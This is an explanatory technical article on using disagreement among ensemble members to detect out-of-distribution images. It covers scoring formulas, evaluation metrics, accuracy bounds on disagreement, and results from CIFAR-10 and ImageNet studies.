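# How much ensemble members should disagree for out-of-distribution detection

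## How several models can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data, such as images of a class absent from training. These inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A detector gives each image a score and flags the image when the score is high, so that a person can look at it before anyone acts on the classifier's answer. Some detectors compute the score from an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task, and flag an image when the models' predictions differ. Much the same problem is also called novelty detection or open-set recognition, and Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) complain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly,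 Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the separate names have kept ideas from spreading between the fields.

### One classifier and an unknown class

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes. Its last layer produces one raw number $z_c$ for each class $c$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p(c)=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

These probabilities, the softmax output, always sum to 1 over the known classes, so the network can't assign any probability to "none of these". Google PAIR's interactive article *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* gives the example of a network trained to read handwritten digits. Given a picture of a shoe, the network still has to pick a digit, and it may classify the shoe as a "2" with complete confidence.

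Because the formula uses an exponential, a modest lead in the raw numbers produces high confidence. In a ten-class network, if one raw number is 5 units above the other nine, which are all equal, its class gets a probability of 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured the effect on a digit classifier. The predicted digit had an average probability of 92% when the inputs were printed letters and 91% when they were random noise.

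Confidence tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on ID ones, so Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed flagging inputs whose largest softmax probability is low. This rule ranked a random letter as more suspicious than a random digit about 85% of the time. However, it misses unknown inputs that look enough like a known class to receive high confidence. Detecting them remains a research problem, as the title of *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) suggests.

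### What further models add

Two networks that learn the task well give the right answers on nearly all the training images and most new ID images, so they agree on those images. Training doesn't determine their answers on other inputs. According to Google PAIR, different networks typically make overconfident predictions on OOD inputs that also differ from one another. One network might label the shoe a "2" and another a "7", each with near certainty. Comparing the two labels then reveals that the shoe is unfamiliar, even though both confidence values are high.

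Yu and Aizawa (2019) looked for this effect directly in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*. They attached two classifiers with different random starting weights to one shared network and trained both on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes. They then compared the two classifiers' outputs on CIFAR-10 images and on OOD images of other objects and scenes. The outputs differed more for most of the OOD images than for the ID images.

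The usual way to get several models is to train a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks trained independently on the same data, differing only in their random starting weights and the order in which they see the data. Researchers had long used ensembles to improve accuracy. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) used them to estimate uncertainty, and recommended five members as a default. They found that random starting weights and shuffling were enough, and that bagging, an older technique that gives each member its own random resample of the training data, made results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, so each member learns from less data.

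In one experiment, the ensemble members learned handwritten digits and then received letters. The averaged prediction became more uncertain on the letters as the ensemble grew, as desired. However, the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

Ensemble members are free to differ on OOD inputs, but that doesn't guarantee they will. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs, so its value for detecting unfamiliar ones needs to be checked empirically.

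### Near and far OOD

That check is harder for near OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, than for far OOD inputs, which plainly differ from it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of some forty detection methods. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, its near OOD inputs are photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, and its far OOD inputs are digits, textures and scenes. *COOkeD* (2025) defines the two groups slightly differently. Its near OOD inputs belong to new classes but otherwise look like the training images, while its far OOD inputs also differ in appearance.

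Papers differ on whether a blurred photograph of a dog is OOD when the training set includes dogs but perhaps no images that blurred. Zhang and colleagues go by the class and count the photograph as ID. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, include artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images among their near OOD cases. Whether a detector is right to flag the blurred dog therefore depends on the convention used.

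Near-OOD inputs are often the ones that matter in practice. Țifrea and colleagues give the example of a hospital that screens chest X-rays for signs of a new disease. Every image is a frontal chest X-ray, and the novel ones differ only in small details. The method they propose, ERD (Ensembles with Regularized Disagreement), tries to confine disagreement to OOD inputs.

A common test imitates this situation by splitting one dataset in two. The classifier trains on half of the classes, and the other half serves as the novel ones. For example, CIFAR10[0:4] against CIFAR10[5:9] means that classes 0 to 4 (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) are ID and classes 5 to 9 (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) are OOD. All the photographs come from the same source, so the detector can't use image size or style to identify the novel ones and has to tell dogs from cats and trucks from automobiles. The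 test is only fair if the members have never been trained on the second half, so they can't start from a network trained on all ten classes. Zhang and colleagues caution that a problem with only five known classes is small and less representative of real use than a benchmark with many.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Țifrea and colleagues describe detection in the language of statistics. The null hypothesis is that the input $x$ is ID. The detector computes a score $s(x)$ and rejects the null hypothesis, flagging $x$ as OOD, when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. Two rates describe how well this works:

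- The power, or true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags.

Lowering the threshold never lowers the false positive rate or the power, and it may raise both. An operator can choose a threshold for a tolerable false positive rate by scoring held-out ID images, which are usually easy to get. Power is harder to know in advance because it depends on which OOD inputs turn up. The same threshold may catch nearly every far OOD image and miss most near ones.

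Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The 85% above for letters against digits is an AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC is usually lower for near OOD than for far OOD, but there are exceptions. Zhang and colleagues used as ID data CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes, and found that the largest-softmax-probability rule reached 0.80 on near OOD and 0.78 on far OOD.

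Two other measures fix the threshold at the point where the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs flagged at that threshold, and TNR@95 is the share correctly passed, so the two add up to 1. They can look much worse than the AUROC. In experiments by Țifrea and colleagues, an ordinary deep ensemble of five members scored an AUROC of 0.80 on CIFAR10[0:4] against CIFAR10[5:9], but its TNR@95 was only 0.39. To catch 95% of the OOD images, the detector had to flag 61% of the ID images as well.

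These definitions treat OOD as the positive class, but some papers treat ID as positive, which changes what their true and false positive rates mean. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) is one of them. It reports that its method, ODIN, cut the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%, with CIFAR-10 as ID and cropped photographs from TinyImageNet as OOD. The 4.3% is the share of OOD images accepted as ID when the detector correctly accepts 95% of ID images. With OOD as the positive class, the same result is a rise in power from 65.3% to 95.7% at a false positive rate of 5%. The AUROC is the same under both conventions, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, if the sign of the score is reversed when the classes are swapped.

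### A score for disagreement

What remains is to turn "the members disagree" into a number. A disagreement score grows as the members' predictions for one input differ more. Țifrea and colleagues use the average distance between pairs of members. For $K$ members with softmax outputs $p_1,\dots,p_K$,

$$s(x)=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(p_i,p_j),\qquad d(p_i,p_j)=\frac12\sum_c\left|p_i(c)-p_j(c)\right|$$

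The distance $d$ is the total variation distance, which measures how much probability would have to move between classes to turn one prediction into the other. It runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no class in common. The sum counts each unordered pair once. Țifrea and colleagues write it over all $i\neq j$, which, read literally, counts every pair twice and doubles the score. Yu and Aizawa's score for two classifiers is also exactly twice the total variation distance, because it omits the factor of one half. Doubling the score doesn't change the AUROC, but a fixed threshold would have to be doubled too.

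Suppose three members know only birds, cats and deer, and the input is a photograph of a horse.

| | Bird | Cat | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Member 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Members 1 and 2 differ by 0.7 on cat and by 0.7 on deer, so the distance between them is half the total, or 0.7. The distance is 0.2 between members 1 and 3, and 0.5 between members 2 and 3. The disagreement score is the average of the three distances, (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.47. With a threshold of 0.3, the detector would flag the horse.

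An older approach averages the members' predictions first and then takes the entropy of the result, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_c \bar p(c)\ln \bar p(c)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the averaged prediction in the last row of the table. Its entropy is about 0.94, not far below the maximum of 1.10 for three classes, so this score would probably flag the horse too. But if all three members give 0.1 for bird, 0.4 for cat and 0.5 for deer on a badly lit photograph of a real deer, the average and its entropy are the same as for the horse, while the disagreement score is 0. Entropy can't distinguish an OOD input on which the members disagree from an ID input on which they are all unsure, because averaging removes the difference. Mutual information, which subtracts the average of the members' entropies from $H(\bar p)$, avoids this problem and also gives 0 for the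 deer.

Țifrea and colleagues prefer the pairwise score because, they argue, entropy flags a band of inputs around the averaged model's decision boundary, and a band wide enough to catch most OOD inputs will also include many ID ones. In their own measurements, however, the pairwise score had no advantage for ordinary deep ensembles. Averaged over six pairs of ID and OOD datasets, entropy reached an AUROC of 0.87 and the pairwise score 0.86. They attribute this to the members being too similar. When all the members give similarly uncertain predictions for an OOD input, entropy is high but the pairwise score is low.

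How much the pairwise score can detect therefore depends on the ensemble's diversity, which is how much its members' predictions differ over a whole set of inputs. A diversity figure is of little use without the kind of input it was measured on, so *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports pairwise disagreement separately for ID, distribution-shifted and OOD images. Identical members would score 0 on all three and miss every OOD input, while members that differed as much on ID images as on OOD images would cause false alarms.

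## Why both too little and too much disagreement fail

According to Țifrea and colleagues, a disagreement detector needs an ensemble that is "just diverse enough". They illustrate this with a drawing of two members that sort points in a plane into two classes. The detector flags every point in the area where the members disagree. If the members have almost the same decision boundary, that area is small and most OOD points fall outside it, so power is low. If the members differ too much, the area also includes ID points, so the false positive rate is high. Training should therefore make the members disagree on OOD inputs and agree on ID inputs, which ERD attempts by stopping training early.

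Țifrea and colleagues found some evidence that ensemble members can disagree too little or too much. On two-dimensional toy data, small networks that started from different random weights learned very similar boundaries, so random weights alone may give too little disagreement. The longer ERD's members trained, the more they tended to disagree on in-distribution images.

The argument in papers on ensemble detection is about which inputs the members should disagree on, though the papers often describe the goal as the right amount of diversity. An ensemble can have a moderate amount of disagreement and still be useless for out-of-distribution detection.

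### The two extremes

Identical ensemble members have a disagreement score of 0 on every input, ID or OOD, so any threshold flags either every input or none. The AUROC is 0.5 because every OOD input ties with every ID input, and a tie counts as half a success.

Now suppose that, on every input, each member puts all its probability on a different class. Every distance is 1, so the score is 1 for all inputs. Any threshold below 1 gives a power and a false positive rate of 100%, and the AUROC is again 0.5.

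Both ensembles fail because their scores don't depend on whether the input is ID or OOD. An ensemble whose members disagreed on a random half of the ID inputs and a random half of the OOD inputs would fail for the same reason. So the failure of the two extremes doesn't show that every ensemble in between is good.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector has two members and flags an input whenever their predicted labels differ. It receives 1,000 ID inputs and 100 inputs from novel classes. The table compares three invented pairs of members. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that come from novel classes.

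| Pair of members | Disagreement on ID inputs | Disagreement on novel inputs | False alarms | Hits | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too alike | 2% | 5% | 20 | 5 | 20% | 0.515 |
| Different mainly on novel inputs | 4% | 80% | 40 | 80 | 67% | 0.88 |
| Too different | 60% | 95% | 600 | 95 | 14% | 0.675 |

The AUROC is easy to work out here because the score is only ever 0 or 1. Write TPR for the true positive rate (the power) and FPR for the false positive rate. A random novel input outscores a random ID input with probability TPR × (1 − FPR). The two tie if the detector flags both or neither, and ties count half:

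$$\text{AUROC}=\text{TPR}(1-\text{FPR})+\tfrac12\big[\text{TPR}\cdot\text{FPR}+(1-\text{TPR})(1-\text{FPR})\big]=\tfrac12+\frac{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{2}$$

The pair that is too alike catches 5 of the 100 novel inputs. The pair that is too different catches 95, but someone would have to look through 695 flagged inputs to find them. That is a precision of 14%, slightly better than the 9% from flagging inputs at random.

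Precision and AUROC rank these two bad pairs differently because precision depends on how common novel inputs are, while AUROC doesn't. Țifrea and colleagues test on equal numbers of ID and OOD images, a mixture in which the pair that is too different would have 61% precision. An operator who expects few novel inputs should therefore worry more about false alarms than an AUROC would suggest.

Over all 1,100 inputs, the three pairs disagree on 2%, 11% and 63%. An overall rate of 11% does not guarantee good detection, because a pair that disagreed on 11% of both the ID and the novel inputs would have the same overall diversity as the good pair but an AUROC of 0.5.

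### How accuracy limits disagreement on ID inputs

Could a pair of good classifiers really disagree on 60% of ID inputs? If two members give different labels to the same input, at least one of them is wrong. With error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ on ID inputs,

$$\Pr(\text{labels differ})\le e_1+e_2.$$

When two members disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two members that are each wrong on 5% of ID inputs can disagree on at most 10% of them, and only if they never make a mistake on the same input. Disagreement on 60% of ID inputs requires an average error rate of at least 30%. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves essentially the same bound for a classifier and any competitor that is nearly as accurate.

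The bound doesn't apply to novel classes, where every available label is wrong. Two members that are perfectly accurate on ID inputs could still disagree on every novel input. But on ID inputs, the two can't disagree too much without becoming inaccurate, so an operator with labeled ID images can spot the problem before seeing any OOD input.

With more than two members, the bound depends on how disagreement is measured. For $K$ members with mean error rate $\bar e$, the disagreement averaged over all pairs is at most $2\bar e$, because the bound above applies to each pair. The chance that at least two members differ can be as high as $K\bar e$ (or 1, if that is smaller), since a single member's mistake is enough to break the agreement. If five members each have 5% error and their mistakes never coincide, the average pair disagrees on 10% of ID inputs, while one member differs from the rest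 on 25% of them.

Marx and colleagues give an example with four linear classifiers and 100 data points. Each classifier is wrong on 25 points, and any two differ on 50, yet there is no point on which all four agree. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) includes a more extreme construction, in which 100 classifiers are each wrong on a different 1% of the inputs. Any two differ on only 2% of the inputs, but no input gets the same label from all 100.

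Real data can show the same pattern. Marx and colleagues trained linear classifiers on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and found one that was only 1% less accurate than the best but disagreed with it on over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which classifier within that 1% margin was used. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) reports that among 100 sampled models with similar test loss, 38% of the people in COMPAS could receive conflicting predictions.

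A detector that flags an input when even one member disagrees with the rest may raise more false alarms as the ensemble grows, even if the new members are as accurate as the old ones. Averaging disagreement over pairs of members avoids this, unless one dissenting member is enough to exceed the threshold.

### How much ID disagreement to expect

Under the bound, two members with the same error rate $e$ can disagree on a fraction of ID inputs between 0 and $2e$. In practice, the fraction is often close to $e$. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same data with different random starting weights or a different data order. They found that the two networks disagreed with each other about as often as either one was wrong.

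They prove that the two rates are equal, averaged over training runs, if the ensemble is calibrated. Calibration here means that among the inputs for which a share $q$ of training runs would predict some class, a share $q$ really belongs to that class. The proof is short for two classes. Take the inputs that a share $q$ of runs would assign to class 0. Two random runs differ on such an input with probability

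$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q).$$

By calibration, a share $q$ of these inputs belongs to class 0, and a random run gets them wrong with probability $1-q$. The remaining $1-q$ belong to class 1, and a random run gets them wrong with probability $q$. The expected error is therefore also $2q(1-q)$. The equality holds for every $q$, so it holds for the inputs as a whole.

In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When the networks differed only in their starting weights, average test error was 33.7% and average disagreement was 30.7%. When they differed only in data order, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%.

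If a detector flags every input on which two members predict different labels, its false positive rate is their rate of disagreement on ID inputs. A calibrated ensemble with a test error of 10% would wrongly flag about 10% of ID inputs, and would need more accurate members to lower that rate. Identical members avoid these false positives only because they aren't calibrated, since they vote unanimously even when they are wrong.

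The floor isn't exact. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) objects that checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. It also reports that deep ensembles become less calibrated as their members disagree more, even on ID data. The equality is therefore least reliable for ensembles that disagree too much. The limit of $e_1+e_2$ still applies to them because it doesn't depend on calibration.

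The theorem also doesn't predict how much the members will disagree on novel classes, because the ensemble can't be calibrated there. Its error rate is 100% whatever the members answer.

In *When are ensembles really effective?*, Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) study the ratio of disagreement to average error. This ratio can't exceed 2, and for a calibrated ensemble it is 1. They found that it tends to be below 1 for networks that can fit their training data perfectly, which agrees with the CIFAR-10 figures above (30.7 / 33.7 = 0.91). Ordinary deep ensembles should therefore raise slightly fewer false alarms than you would expect from their test error.

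Theisen and colleagues studied accuracy, for which a high ratio of disagreement to error is good. They prove, under a mild condition, that majority voting can reduce the error rate by at most a fraction equal to this ratio. For example, if the members disagree on 2% of ID inputs and are wrong on 10%, voting can remove at most a fifth of the errors. Using one ensemble for both accuracy and OOD detection creates a conflict, because the ID disagreement that lets members correct one another also causes false alarms.

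### Why fitting the training data isn't enough

These limits depend on accuracy on new ID inputs, but training directly controls only accuracy on the training data. A flexible network can classify every training image correctly and still do badly on new images from the same distribution.

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) produced such networks on purpose in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then continued training it with the correct labels until it classified every training image correctly. It classified only 56.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 84.8% for a network that started from ordinary random weights and also fitted the training images perfectly.

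These two accuracies alone show that the networks must disagree on at least 29% of the test images. When two networks give an image the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so a difference in accuracy can only come from images they label differently. They could disagree on as many as 59%, the sum of their error rates. A detector that flags images the networks label differently would therefore flag at least 29% of ID images, although the networks agree on every training image.

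People don't normally start training from random labels, and the effect depended on leaving out two common precautions, data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping the images) and a penalty on large weights. When Liu and colleagues used both, the two starting points led to accuracies of 94.7% and 94.2%, so the networks can differ on at most 11% of ID images. The training procedure, as well as the training data, therefore determines how much members disagree on new ID inputs.

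*Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) studied how to choose which examples a person should label next. It defined the region of uncertainty, which later work often calls the disagreement region, as the set of inputs on which at least two candidate classifiers disagree even though both fit all the training examples. If the correct classifier is among the candidates, the probability that a new input falls in this region is an upper limit on the error of any candidate that fits the training examples.

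A single network reveals little of the region where classifiers that fit the training data disagree. Cohn and colleagues considered estimating this region from the inputs for which a network's output was between 0.1 and 0.9, but they found that training tends to produce sharp boundaries and high confidence even where there are no data. In one of their examples, the positive class consisted of two separate areas, and the initial sample contained no positive examples from one of them. The network's uncertain inputs all lay near the area it had seen, and it never found the other in ten rounds of requesting more labels. An ensemble whose members are too alike can fail in the same way, because it samples only a few similar classifiers from the many that fit the data.

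At the opposite extreme, *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) analyzes a classifier that declines to answer whenever the classifiers that fit the training data are not unanimous. If the labels contain no noise and the correct classifier is among the candidates, this rule never gives a wrong answer. For a finite set of candidates, the share of inputs it rejects shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of training examples, but this bound does not extend to infinite sets. Even with linear classifiers, the rule has to reject everything for some input distributions. All the inputs in the analysis come from the training distribution, so every rejection would be a false alarm for an OOD detector that used this rule.

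For linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener give a simple way to test whether an input lies in the disagreement region. They add the input to the training data with a positive label and check whether a linear classifier can still fit every example, then repeat this with a negative label. If both attempts succeed, the input is in the region, because the training data don't determine its label.

Liu and colleagues point out that standard neural network architectures can memorize the whole CIFAR-10 training set with random labels. Such a network could presumably also fit one more image with any label, so nearly every new image, ID or OOD, would lie in the disagreement region. An ensemble of every network that fits the training data would then flag almost everything. Real ensembles avoid this because ordinary training finds only some of those networks, and the methods for increasing diversity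 change which ones it finds.

### The level of disagreement and the gap

So far the detector has mostly flagged any difference in labels, so ID disagreement equals the false positive rate. But the pairwise score is graded, and an operator can move its threshold, so how high the ID scores are matters less than how well they are separated from the OOD scores.

Suppose the scores follow normal distributions. The next table compares three invented ensembles, each with its own threshold chosen to flag 5% of ID inputs.

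| Ensemble | Mean ID score | Mean OOD score | Standard deviation | AUROC | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 64% |
| High scores | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 64% |
| High scores, more spread out | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 26% |

Adding 0.5 to every score does no harm if the operator also raises the threshold from 0.18 to 0.68. If the threshold stayed at 0.18, the detector would flag practically every ID input. Spreading the scores out makes the ID and OOD distributions overlap more, which worsens detection wherever the threshold is.

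High disagreement on ID inputs therefore causes false alarms only if the threshold stays fixed or the gap between the ID and OOD distributions shrinks.

High ID scores don't even require inaccurate members. Suppose two members both give the correct class a probability of 0.4, and each divides the other 0.6 equally between two classes that the other member rules out. Their labels are the same and correct, but their disagreement score is 0.6. The accuracy bound has a version for graded scores, in which the probability that each member withholds from the correct class $y$ takes the place of its error rate:

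$$d(p_i,p_j)\le \big(1-p_i(y)\big)+\big(1-p_j(y)\big)$$

Accurate members can thus have high ID scores if they are unsure of their correct answers, but their scores must be low if they are confident.

Too much disagreement may still cause trouble because the score can't exceed 1. When Țifrea and colleagues tracked scores during ERD's training, the scores of far OOD images were concentrated at the maximum, while ID scores tended to keep rising. Once the OOD scores have reached the maximum, more diversity can only raise the ID scores and narrow the gap. Near OOD scores sometimes overlapped considerably with ID scores.

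Some of the overlap comes from the inputs themselves. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites evidence that the predictions of equally good models vary most near decision boundaries, where an ID input could plausibly belong to either of two classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that being unsure which known class an input belongs to is different from being unsure whether it belongs to any of them.

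Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a detector that used those features to measure distance from the known classes had an AUROC of only 0.54. Telling a cat from an airplane or a truck doesn't require the features that separate cats from dogs. Other networks trained on the same three classes may well lack those features too. If so, they would all label dogs as cats, and the disagreement score would stay low.

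## Ordinary deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

A deep ensemble relies on chance differences in training to make its members disagree on OOD inputs. Two 2022 studies of image classifiers found that this disagreement added little information beyond the members' own uncertainty. Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed but more favorable to disagreement.

### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

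Mutual information, mentioned earlier as a score that is 0 when all the members are unsure in the same way, is the entropy of the average prediction minus the members' average entropy:

$$\text{MI}(x)=H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

Suppose two members both predict (0.5, 0.5) over two classes. The average prediction and each member's prediction have an entropy of 0.693, so the mutual information is 0. If one member instead predicts (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693, but each member's prediction has an entropy of only 0.056, so the mutual information is about 0.637.

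Many papers call mutual information "epistemic uncertainty" (uncertainty from a lack of knowledge) and the members' average entropy "aleatoric uncertainty" (uncertainty from ambiguity in the input). These names suggest that mutual information should rise on OOD inputs even if the members' average entropy stays the same.

### Shifted images of familiar classes

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested that prediction with a similar decomposition. They measured the uncertainty of a single prediction as

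$$U(p)=1-\sum_c p(c)^2,$$

which is the chance that two labels drawn at random from $p$ differ. The uncertainty of the average prediction then splits exactly into the members' average uncertainty and the variance of their probabilities, summed over the classes:

$$U(\bar p)=\frac1K\sum_k U(p_k)+\text{Var}$$

For the two confident members above, 0.02 of the total 0.5 comes from their own uncertainty and 0.48 from variance. For the two unsure members, the entire 0.5 comes from their own uncertainty.

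Abe and colleagues examined five-member ensembles, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. As expected, the variance was higher on shifted images than on ID images. But when they compared ID and shifted images on which the members were, on average, equally unsure, the variance was nearly the same. The differences were either a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

So the shifted datasets contained more images that made individual members unsure, and members disagree more about such images whether or not they are shifted. Exact Bayesian inference, which weights every candidate model by how well it explains the training data, did give higher variance on OOD inputs at a fixed level of uncertainty. Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble members are a biased substitute for exact inference.

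They also looked at what the variance does measure. The Brier score is the squared distance between a prediction and the correct answer, and averaging the members' predictions improves it by exactly the variance. Replacing one network with a single larger one improved the score on mostly the same images, and the correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on ID images and 0.76 on a newly collected CIFAR-10 test set. High variance therefore marks images that a better classifier would predict more accurately. This reasoning does not extend to images from unknown classes, which no classifier limited to the known classes can label correctly.

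The shifted data in this experiment were new photographs of the training classes and artificially corrupted versions of the test images, so every image belonged to a training class. Under the convention that defines OOD by class, all of them would count as ID.

### New classes on ImageNet

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested new classes. They trained five standard ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes. Their nine OOD datasets ranged from other ImageNet classes similar to the training ones to textures, medical images and random noise.

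One of the scores they compared was energy, which uses the raw numbers $z_c$ from a network's last layer:

$$E(x)=-\ln\sum_c e^{z_c}$$

Unlike the softmax output, energy depends on the overall level of the raw numbers. In the earlier ten-class example, a lead of 5 gives 94% confidence at any level. The energy is −5.1 if the raw numbers are 5 for one class and 0 for the others, but −15.1 if they are 15 for one class and 10 for the others. Networks tend to produce larger raw numbers for familiar inputs, so a detector flags inputs with high energy.

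The table gives averages over the nine OOD datasets. Xia and Bouganis don't specify whether ID or OOD counts as positive for FPR@95, but lower is better either way.

| Score | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy | 0.860 | 62.1% |
| One network, energy | 0.886 | 47.7% |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.835 | 78.8% |
| Ensemble, entropy of the average prediction | 0.882 | 58.0% |
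| Ensemble, members' average entropy | 0.881 | 57.5% |
| Ensemble, members' average energy | 0.902 | 43.4% |

Mutual information, which measures how much the five networks disagree, performed worst of the scores. It did worse than the entropy of a single network's prediction while requiring five times as much computation. The choice of score also mattered more than the number of networks, since energy from one network outperformed entropy from five.

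The gaps between methods were small on near OOD data and larger on far OOD data, which the averages don't show. On the ImageNet classes most similar to the known ones, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.779, practically tied with single-network entropy at 0.782. On nature photographs from iNaturalist, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.820 and entropy 0.896, with an FPR@95 of 90% and 59% respectively. Averaged energy's lead also came from the easier datasets, since its AUROC on the similar classes was only 0.776, below that of mutual information.

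### Why unsure members rarely disagree strongly

Most of the OOD images made the individual members unsure, which is why entropy detected them fairly well. (One sentence in the paper has average entropy lower on OOD data, but the results only make sense if it is higher.) Xia and Bouganis argue that this same uncertainty kept mutual information low, because high mutual information requires members that are confident in different answers. The effect is easy to reproduce with two members and two classes:

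| Predictions | Members' average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.673 | 0.020 |

In every row, the members predict different labels, but mutual information falls almost to zero as they become less confident. The pairwise score also falls, from 0.98 to 0.20, so switching to it wouldn't remove the problem.

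With 200 classes, however, members with uncertain predictions could still disagree strongly. For example, each of five members could spread its probability evenly over a separate set of 40 classes. Their average entropy would be 3.69, and their mutual information would be 1.61, the highest value possible for five members. The real members' predictions evidently overlapped far more, presumably because networks trained on the same images assign probability to much the same classes when shown an unfamiliar object.

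The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information was the best of the ensemble's softmax-based scores. This dataset consists of OOD images selected because a trained network classified them with high confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that this selection made the members individually confident, so they could contradict one another. They cite a similar finding in machine translation, where disagreement revealed when models confidently copied unfamiliar text instead of translating it. A shoe that one network labels "2" and another labels "7" is the same kind of input. Disagreement is most useful for OOD inputs that members confidently assign to different classes, and most of the nine datasets contained few of them.

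### Averaging detectors instead of measuring disagreement

Although disagreement was a poor signal, ensembles still detected OOD images better than single networks. Xia and Bouganis propose that each member acts as a separate detector, using its entropy or energy to classify images as ID or OOD. The members make different mistakes, so averaging their scores cancels some of them, just as averaging their predictions improves ordinary classification.

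They support this with a standard inequality. Convert member $k$'s score into a probability $q_k$ that it assigns to the correct verdict, ID or OOD. Then

$$-\ln\Big(\frac1K\sum_k q_k\Big)\le-\frac1K\sum_k\ln q_k,$$

so the averaged detector's loss is never greater than the average loss of its members. If two members assign 0.9 and 0.3 to the correct verdict, their losses are 0.11 and 1.20, for an average of 0.65. The averaged probability is 0.6, and its loss is only 0.51.

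The inequality concerns this loss and doesn't guarantee a higher AUROC. It also doesn't guarantee that the ensemble will beat its best member. But the explanation fits the measurements, in which averaging raised the AUROC from 0.860 to 0.881 for entropy and from 0.886 to 0.902 for energy.

Diversity still matters under this account, because averaging identical detectors would achieve nothing when they all make the same mistakes. The members need to misjudge different images, but the ensemble doesn't have to measure how much they differ on a given image.

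### Too little diversity or the wrong signal?

The ImageNet-200 ensemble fell between the two extremes. Its AUROC of 0.835 is far above chance, so its members disagreed more on OOD images than on ID ones. But when Xia and Bouganis compared images with the same average entropy, mutual information was again similar on ID and OOD images, except for a slight difference on textures. This extends Abe and colleagues' finding to new classes.

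One interpretation is that the members responded too similarly to unfamiliar objects, even though random seeds gave them different weights. If so, a method that increased their disagreement on OOD images would make it a useful signal. ERD, which uses ordinary deep ensembles as a baseline, is based on this idea. The other interpretation is that disagreement is the wrong signal for these models. Each model's own uncertainty already rises on most novel images, so more diversity would mainly add noise.

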